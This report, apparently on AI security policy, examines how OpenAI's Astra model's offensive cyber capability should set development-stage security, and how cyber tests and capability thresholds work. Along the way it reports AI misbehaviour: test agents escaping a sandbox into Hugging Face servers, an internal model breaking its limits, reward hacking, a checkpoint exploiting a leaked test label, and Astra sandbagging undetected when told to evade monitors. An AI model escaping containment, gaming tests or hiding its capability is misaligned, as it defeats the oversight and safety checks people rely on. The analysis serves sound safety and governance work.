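# How a frontier model's offensive cyber capability should set security requirements during its development

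## Capability, development stages and the two kinds of security

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists those requirements, most of which concern the computers on which OpenAI trains and tests its models.

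Astra is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, build working attacks on them, or carry out an intrusion. Defenders want much of the same ability, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. But a developer trains and tests its models in its own development environment (clusters, networks, tools, credentials), and the software there has flaws too. A model that can break into other people's systems may also be able to escape from that environment, and it is a model worth stealing. Both problems arise before anyone has decided whether to release the model.

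### The vocabulary

A language model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The Decoder, in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, quotes OpenAI describing them as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment in its training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run, partly to avoid losing all their progress in a crash. One run therefore leaves many files that a thief might want.

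An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Software around the model passes the model's output to the tools as commands, returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends, sometimes after hours or days. Companies test agents in sandboxes. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes a sandbox as a confined environment that should keep anything inside it separate from the rest of the world. But a sandbox is also software, and can have flaws that neither its maker nor its user knows about.

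An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a flaw to gain access to a system or control of it. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and many known flaws have no working exploit. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. No patch exists, so an exploit for a zero-day works even on a fully updated system.

A hardened target is a system whose owners have invested seriously in resisting attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the word "hardened" in defining both of its cyber capability thresholds, High and Critical, but does not define the word itself. These thresholds are the levels of ability that trigger duties under the framework. Deciding how much investment counts as serious therefore takes judgement, and that judgement affects which level a model gets.

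### From pretraining to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division is a little coarse for security purposes, because what a model can access changes more than once during the research stage. Six stages are more useful, of which the first four are development stages. The stages overlap in practice, because a developer can test one checkpoint while training continues on the next.

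In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. Its weights already exist as files, but it has no tools, takes no actions and interacts with nothing outside the program that trains it. At this point the developer knows little about the model's cyber skill. The developer can forecast it from earlier models or test a checkpoint, but a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions poorly, so a low score may reflect the test more than the model's skill. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will assess a suitable checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

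In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them. Tasks that involve coding or using a computer require the model to act, so this is the first stage at which it runs as an agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI gives models in training browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, all inside a closed environment with an offline collection of web material in place of the live internet. The rule against live internet access dates only from the autumn of 2026. At this stage a model can also reach the software that reads its output. OpenAI's new isolation rules, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), extend to programs that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs they process.

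During reinforcement learning, the developer's knowledge of the model is mostly out of date because training keeps changing it. Both the model's skill and its behaviour are uncertain. Models in training often learn reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the intended task, and the work of making the model behave as intended (alignment) is still under way. OpenAI concludes that it must rely on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well. It published guidelines for this stage in September 2026. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

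In capability testing, the developer tries to find out the most that a model can do. Drawing out that maximum is called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would aim for the same setup. The company therefore deliberately creates the model's most dangerous configuration on its own premises. The model can access its practice targets, its tools, and any services the test needs to run. Gold reports that in one OpenAI test those services included limited network access for installing software; in July 2026 that boundary failed, and the agents under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

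Testing gives the developer an estimate of the model's capability. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since better tools and methods may later draw out more. The developer also has to decide how secure the test environment must be before it has measured the capability.

At internal deployment the developer's own staff start using the model for practical work, and its access widens abruptly. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company builds its next models on some of these systems. The developer has test results by this stage, but they may miss a good deal. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave a small number of staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods.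 In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reports that limits which had held earlier models did not hold this one, that its existing tests had captured none of these failures, and that it withdrew access. It then turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI presents the episode as support for widening access in steps, with monitoring at each step. The steps did limit the damage, but the company discovered which tests it had lacked only when the model was already working on real systems.

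Outside testers, such as government institutes and non-profit evaluators, give a second opinion on a model's capability and sometimes on the developer's safeguards. One of them, METR, wants evaluators to examine frontier models before developers scale them up or deploy them, under formal arrangements with firm commitments on access. It did not yet have such arrangements at the end of 2025. The weights usually stay with the developer and the testers use the model over a network, but the agent's tools may run on the testers' machines, so its actions take effect there. The developer cannot secure those machines itself. In August 2026 OpenAI committed to giving its testing partners recommended security controls for their riskier work.

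At release the model goes to customers, who connect it to their own files, accounts and software. The developer now knows the model better than at any earlier stage, but knows less about its users. It has trained the model to refuse some requests and has set up monitoring. It can also withhold some features from most customers. OpenAI, for example, limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

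A model's reach and its developer's knowledge of its capabilities therefore do not grow at the same pace. During reinforcement learning or testing, a model can already act, with its refusal training unfinished or its refusals deliberately reduced, while the developer is still finding out what it can do.

### Weight security and containment

"Security" has two meanings in this field. Weight security protects the weights from theft by people or their tools, for example by encrypting stored checkpoints so that a thief can't run a copied file without the key. Containment limits what a model can reach from the environment in which it runs, for example by using a sandbox with no route to the internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of containment as a "strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use", which has to hold even when agents make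 sustained and sophisticated attempts to cross it.

One kind of security protects the model from attackers trying to gain access to it, and the other protects against harm the model itself could do while running inside the developer's systems.

Protecting a model's weights from theft does not restrict what the model does when it runs. Encrypting a checkpoint, for example, protects the file in storage, but the hardware must decrypt the weights before the model can run, and the encryption does not affect which commands the agent then sends to its tools. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes methods for keeping the weights confidential even while the model runs, so that whoever operates the machine cannot read them. This removes one way to steal the weights, but the agent must still send commands to be useful, and it could use them to attack a neighboring server.

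Conversely, a sandbox may confine an agent perfectly while someone uses a stolen staff login to copy the checkpoints from storage.

Some measures serve both purposes. A strict limit on outgoing network traffic hampers an agent trying to reach other systems. It also hampers a thief trying to copy out the weights, because a frontier model's weights are very large files. Narrow access rights can serve both purposes too, provided the agent does not inherit the broad rights of the employee who started it.

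A model might copy its own weights out of the company, a case on the border between containment and weight security. The loss is the same as in a theft, but containment has failed if the model acts unprompted, and weight security has failed if a person directs it. Transformer, in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, raises the second possibility, in which an insider gets a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. Investigators might struggle to tell from the logs alone whether a person had directed the model.

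OpenAI's August 2026 announcement listed the two kinds of security together, with encryption and "enhanced model weight protections" alongside isolated test environments and sandboxed execution. The Preparedness Framework separates them more, placing limits on a model's internet access, credentials and file access under safeguards against a misaligned model, and encryption and staff access rights under security controls. The distinction is worth keeping because a company can truthfully claim to have strengthened its security when it has improved only one kind.

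### Why duties first sat at release

Companies had protected unreleased models against theft for some time. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that in 2024 OpenAI described time-limited access rights for its researchers and special controls on unreleased weights. Most formal duties triggered by a model's dangerous capabilities did not apply until the company wanted to deploy it.

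Part of the reason is historical. In *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its framework, OpenAI traced its safety procedures to its experience with "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from their use. A company that learns from releases will tend to put its checks at release. The main threat considered was another reason to put them there, since hostile outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it.

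Another reason was that the models were weak. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that even without safeguards they could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. If that is right, the same models posed no severe risk inside the company either, but this reasoning does not extend to models capable enough to pose such risks.

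The 2025 framework did set some requirements for development. For a model at the High threshold, OpenAI required security controls during development and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For a model at the Critical threshold, it required safeguards during development regardless of release plans. OpenAI had no such model at the time and had not yet specified those safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which addresses Californian and European law, still focuses on release. The framework's processes cover models that the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases".

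METR had already argued in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or build nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wanted the same for developers of powerful AI. The comparison is fair on timing but weaker in that a laboratory generally knows which pathogen it is storing, whereas an AI developer finds out what it has made by training and testing it.

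By August 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged in writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It paused parts of its frontier training that summer and again in September, and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

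Requiring every protection from the first day of training would be expensive. OpenAI reports great cost and delay to its research from the new isolation rules, and estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A developer that applied the strictest rules to every model at every stage would spend much of that money on models that could not pose a threat. But waiting for proof of danger could mean acting only after an incident. Security requirements therefore need to specify which capabilities require which protections, and when to measure those capabilities.

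## How offensive cyber capability is measured

To carry out an intrusion, an attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it, move from one machine to the next and stay unnoticed throughout. No single test covers all of these skills. Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from exploit-writing benchmarks, attacks on simulated networks, estimates of the longest task a model can complete, and experts' trials of a model on real software.

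### Exploit-writing benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to read it. Grading is easy because the tester only has to check whether the model submitted the right text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, each challenge tests a specific skill in isolation.

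*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) applied the idea to widely used software. The benchmark contains 898 flaws that once affected real programs: 520 in ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code on the target with privileges it should not have. Only code with those privileges can read the flag. A second AI agent then checks the record of each success to see whether the first agent used the intended flaw.

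That last check excludes many successes. Wang and colleagues counted only 157 of the 226 flags that Mythos Preview captured, and 120 of the 210 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured. In the excluded runs, the agents had broken in through a different flaw, usually a nearby one they noticed while studying the first. The rule makes the scores comparable but leaves out evidence that the models can find flaws as well as exploit them.

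The main results also come from targets with their standard defences switched off. One such defence shuffles the locations of code and data in memory so that an attacker can't predict them. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. The main results therefore overstate how well these models would do against a normally protected machine.

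OpenAI now reports ExploitGym scores when it releases cyber models. In November 2026, it reported a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, and 32.1% for the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra itself scored 42.4% (The Insider, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*).

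These numbers can't be compared with those from May to establish a trend, because the test conditions differed. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 869 tasks, keeps the agent offline and limits its tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) instead of its time. In June, CyberMaterial reported 39.5% for an updated GPT-5.5 cyber model, well above the 32.1% that OpenAI reported in November for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. The lower score seems more likely to come from a change in the benchmark or its settings than from a loss of skill.

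The highest possible score is also unknown, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable and the benchmark doesn't have a reference solution for every task. It gives no credit for an exploit that nearly works, although a skilled attacker could finish one by hand. ExploitBench, a smaller benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for each of 16 steps toward full control. In both benchmarks, the tester supplies the flaw, and the agent attacks a single program with nobody watching for the attack.

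### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. The step count also measures progress by models that never finish, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which averaged 16 steps.

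A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, which it finished in 3 of 10 runs.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools. Agents started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

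AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest result, dated 1 December 2026. The Zero Energy range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a route through it. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and given no further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

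Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run company network in some respects. Each machine had software that automatically looks for malicious programs, but there was no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. None of the three ranges measures how the models would perform against people trying to stop them.

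### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the suite to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

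The measure is mainly used to show how fast capability is changing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raises the growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

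The suite had too few difficult tasks to settle the question. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The pre-Mythos trend is fairly solid by comparison, since the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

Other groups get similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found that offensive cyber capability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). For software tasks in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data.

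The time a task takes a person is a rough measure of how hard it is for a model, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard. The trend also doesn't show how models perform against defended systems or when a model will reach a particular capability threshold, as AISI points out. A developer can use the trend to judge how much time it has to build stronger security, but needs other evidence to decide what a given model can do.

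### Expert-led assessment of real software

A developer can also give a model a current browser or operating system in a laboratory and have it look for zero-days. OpenAI calls in-depth testing of this kind a "deep dive" in its Preparedness Framework and uses it to check the results of the automated tests.

A test of offensive capability has to separate the model's skill from the experts'. In most AI-assisted security research, a person suggests ideas, points the agent at a promising part of the program and tells it when to abandon a dead end. When OpenAI tested Astra on a browser and an operating-system kernel, its experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but were not allowed to contribute knowledge or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it built working exploits for both targets. OpenAI reports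 that the experts' checks found the first browser exploit had worked on a build that lacked some of the released product's protections, so they had Astra adapt it to the official release.

GPT-6 Cyber has produced larger numbers. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. Mozilla's classification is a useful outside check, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result provides a baseline for the kernel test. But neither result shows how much the researchers contributed, and the Astra tests were designed to exclude such help.

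Of the four methods, testing on real targets gives the most direct evidence, but its results are the hardest to reproduce. Each trial takes up scarce experts' time and covers one product. Once the maker has fixed the flaws, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. OpenAI also withholds product names and technical details while systems may remain unpatched, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking its account. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have done better with another week or another product.

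### Elicitation

Every test measures a model together with its setup, and changing the setup can alter the score more than changing the model. For example, with OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none of the ExploitGym tasks, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. ETV Bharat reports that on RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, in a configuration called Daybreak Blue, refused them all. Both zero scores reflect safeguards, so they don't show what someone who stole the weights could do with the model.

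A model may also stop too soon. The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 ExploitGym tasks, but Opus 4.7 solved 7 because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. Better instructions might have made it continue.

Time limits and token budgets hold some models back more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing because it had stopped making progress within the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, so the two-hour limit had understated its capability. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over the years, and acknowledges that this understates their capability. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and expects that the newest models would do better with more.

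An attacker can also solve more tasks by using several models. The best model in the ExploitGym paper solved 157 tasks in the main test, but all the models together solved 239 when the longer runs are included.

Developers have to close these gaps through elicitation before an attacker does. The Preparedness Framework requires elicitation to match the access that OpenAI expects attackers to have, so if the company plans to publish a model's weights, it should also test what the model can do after further training. For the same reason, a developer deciding how well to guard its weights against theft should want to know what further training could add. It may add considerably to the model's capability. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Astra for security work, scored six points higher than Astra on ExploitGym.

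All of this supports OpenAI's rule that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. AISI likewise says its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

### Scores that mislead

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. It occurs when the answers to a test, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose flaws are all publicly known. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI concluded that contamination may have inflated the score, and rebuilt the test with flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may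 not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder. Remembering old flaws is still useful to an attacker, since many systems go unpatched for years, but it is poor evidence that a model can find zero-days.

Test environments can leak answers in other ways. In a biology test in the same system card, some interim checkpoints used a label the testers had left in the environment to work out how many correct answers each question had. Building a benchmark on private material avoids the first problem but not this kind of leak.

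A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is more capable. OpenAI's best score on its internal capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the test because it was saturated. Replacements take time to build and may soon become saturated too. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

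Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently. The Insider reports that OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by making its tests resemble real conditions, but realistic tests can be riskier. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because attackers have it too, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October 2026 it had tightened internet access and could resume most of its testing. Such restrictions are necessary, but an agent that lacks an attacker's tools may score lower than an attacker would.

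Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most troubling possibility because it would make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without its monitors detecting it. This was largely in experiments that instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is evidence that Astra can sandbag but not that it does so uninstructed. The Preparedness Framework's two responses are to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. Both are difficult if testers cannot tell which results to distrust.

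Even so, there is some evidence that the benchmarks measure a skill that carries over to real systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone, because several independent benchmarks had already indicated that frontier models without safeguards could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI made this argument after the attack, when it was easier to see which scores mattered.

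Different tests can rank the same model differently. AISI found that one open-weight model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. A developer that had run only the narrow tasks would have overestimated the model's ability to complete such an attack.

### What ten runs can show

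Ranges are slow and expensive to run, so testers often report only ten attempts. Mythos Preview finished a range in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of one in four. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures therefore do not rule out rates below about 26% at the usual 95% level of confidence.

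| Successes | True rates that fit the result | Type of 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | two-sided |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | two-sided |
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% | one-sided |
| 0 of 59 | up to 5% | one-sided |
| 0 of 299 | up to 1% | one-sided |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had never finished, are further evidence that the later one was better.

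Low success rates matter because attackers can often try again. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This assumes failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, which is true on a cyber range without defenders but less so on a network where the first failure alerts someone.

More runs would narrow the uncertainty, and a frontier developer can afford them. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $128,000. But repeated runs on the same range would provide very little evidence of how the model would perform on a network with different software and different configuration mistakes.

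### What it takes to rule a capability out

One genuine success can show that a model has a capability, but a failure rules it out only if lack of skill is the best explanation. Testers therefore have to exclude refusal, an exhausted budget, poor tools, bad luck and sandbagging. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is more informative than most because two other models succeeded on the same range, which shows it was solvable. Even so, a larger budget or better supporting software might have changed the result.

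OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". No laboratory can test a model on all of those, so testers have to argue from a sample of targets. The argument that a model is below the threshold is fairly strong when the model, given generous tools and time, repeatedly fails at tasks much easier than those the threshold describes. It is weak when the model succeeds at everything just below the threshold, and a saturated test cannot support it at all, because the test shows no failures.

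A conclusion that a model lacks a capability soon becomes outdated, because it applies only to the checkpoint tested and the elicitation methods used at the time. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview at first completed no runs on Cooling Tower, but within about a month a new checkpoint of the same model completed three in ten. A developer that ruled out a capability early in training would have to test for it again as training continued and when better tools appeared.

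OpenAI's statement on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the capability in Astra is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that Astra has it. A developer may have to say the same about any model whose test results are not far enough below the threshold. OpenAI had partly accepted this in December 2025, when it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

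## How test results become a capability level

A company's rules tie security requirements to described levels of capability, and someone at the company has to judge whether the evidence puts a model at one of those levels. A benchmark score alone therefore doesn't trigger a requirement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once had "low" and "medium" levels below High and Critical, but OpenAI dropped them in 2025 because they didn't affect how it ran the framework.

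### The High and Critical definitions

OpenAI's High and Critical levels both refer to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. The framework describes two ways of doing this, and either is enough. Critical also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one.

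| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit condition | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. | A model with tools finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems in real use. No human intervenes. |
| Attack condition | The model automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets. | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. |

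For the exploit condition, Critical differs from High mostly in breadth and difficulty. A High model must be able to find and exploit flaws that would be useful in a real operation, while a Critical model must be able to do this with zero-days in many systems that have been hardened against attack. The phrase "all severity levels" means that its exploits must include the most serious kind, which give an attacker the most control. The definition allows tools, so OpenAI can't discount a success just because the model needed a debugger.

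The attack condition for Critical changes the targets from "reasonably hardened" to "hardened" and requires a novel strategy. OpenAI's examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, which is how an intruder directs machines already taken over. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are scarce and defenders can't predict them. The two conditions overlap, because a model that finds a zero-day and uses it in a complete attack on hardened targets could be Critical under the attack condition even if it can't do the same to the "many" systems the other condition requires.

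A model's capability level depends heavily on adjectives that the framework leaves undefined. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, describes the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high. It also objects that High requires automation, although AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. The framework's wording partly answers this objection, because a model reaches High by removing bottlenecks, "including by" automating, so a model that made a mediocre hacker as productive as an excellent one could arguably qualify. But both of the framework's examples involve automation, and a company that wanted to avoid the High label could easily read the definition as requiring it.

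### From scores to a decision

The process begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For each test, the company sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level. Setting it in advance is important because a company that had already seen the model's score could set the threshold just above it.

The biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card show how this works. In one test, models find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave the test to 12 scientists with PhDs and set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4%. Counting its refusals as correct, for a cautious upper estimate, raised its score to 63.5%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are saturated, but treats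 Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

The system card gives no comparable pass marks for the cyber tests. It reports that OpenAI retired two older tests it had used to assess High, and adopted four public benchmarks and two internal ones. Readers can compare Astra's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't tell what score OpenAI would have taken as a sign of Critical capability. Human baselines would also be of limited help, because the Critical exploit condition describes a range of work that probably no single expert could do.

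OpenAI compiles the automated results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model is neither High nor Critical. It can also ask for a deep dive, which may include attacks by human experts or testing by an outside organisation. Under the framework, the group judges all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no score automatically determines the capability level.

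That judgement is useful when a test misleads. Under a mechanical rule, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have counted despite the signs of contamination. But judgement also leaves room for pressure, and the advisory group isn't independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. So the people who decide whether a model is Critical are also responsible for the delay and expense that a Critical rating causes.

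Capability determinations also depend on the staff who do the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team weeks before it had to make its first Critical determination.

The framework also commits OpenAI to start work on the safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal decision. Even a forecast that a model will reach Critical requires additional safeguards during development. A forecast has to meet a much lower standard than a finding, and OpenAI relied on this difference in August 2026.

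### Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, was also High. In early August, a few days of internal testing showed a large advance in Astra's coding and cyber skills. OpenAI says these results and expert assessments led it to conclude on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, while testing continued.

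On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) outlines the evidence, and the system card followed two days later.

Astra's benchmark results were striking, but the tests didn't closely match the Critical definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but ExploitBench supplies known flaws, and the Critical exploit condition is about zero-days. To avoid contamination, OpenAI also built a set of 20 newer high-severity flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to figures that the security vendor Penligent attributes to OpenAI's launch materials, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% on this set, compared with Astra's 39%. While working on these tasks, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Those discoveries are better evidence of whether Astra meets the Critical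 definition than either of Astra's scores.

The expert-led tests came closer to the definition. Astra produced its first browser exploit after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI reports that the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. Astra also built an exploit for a hardened operating-system kernel in less than 12 hours. This exploit gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

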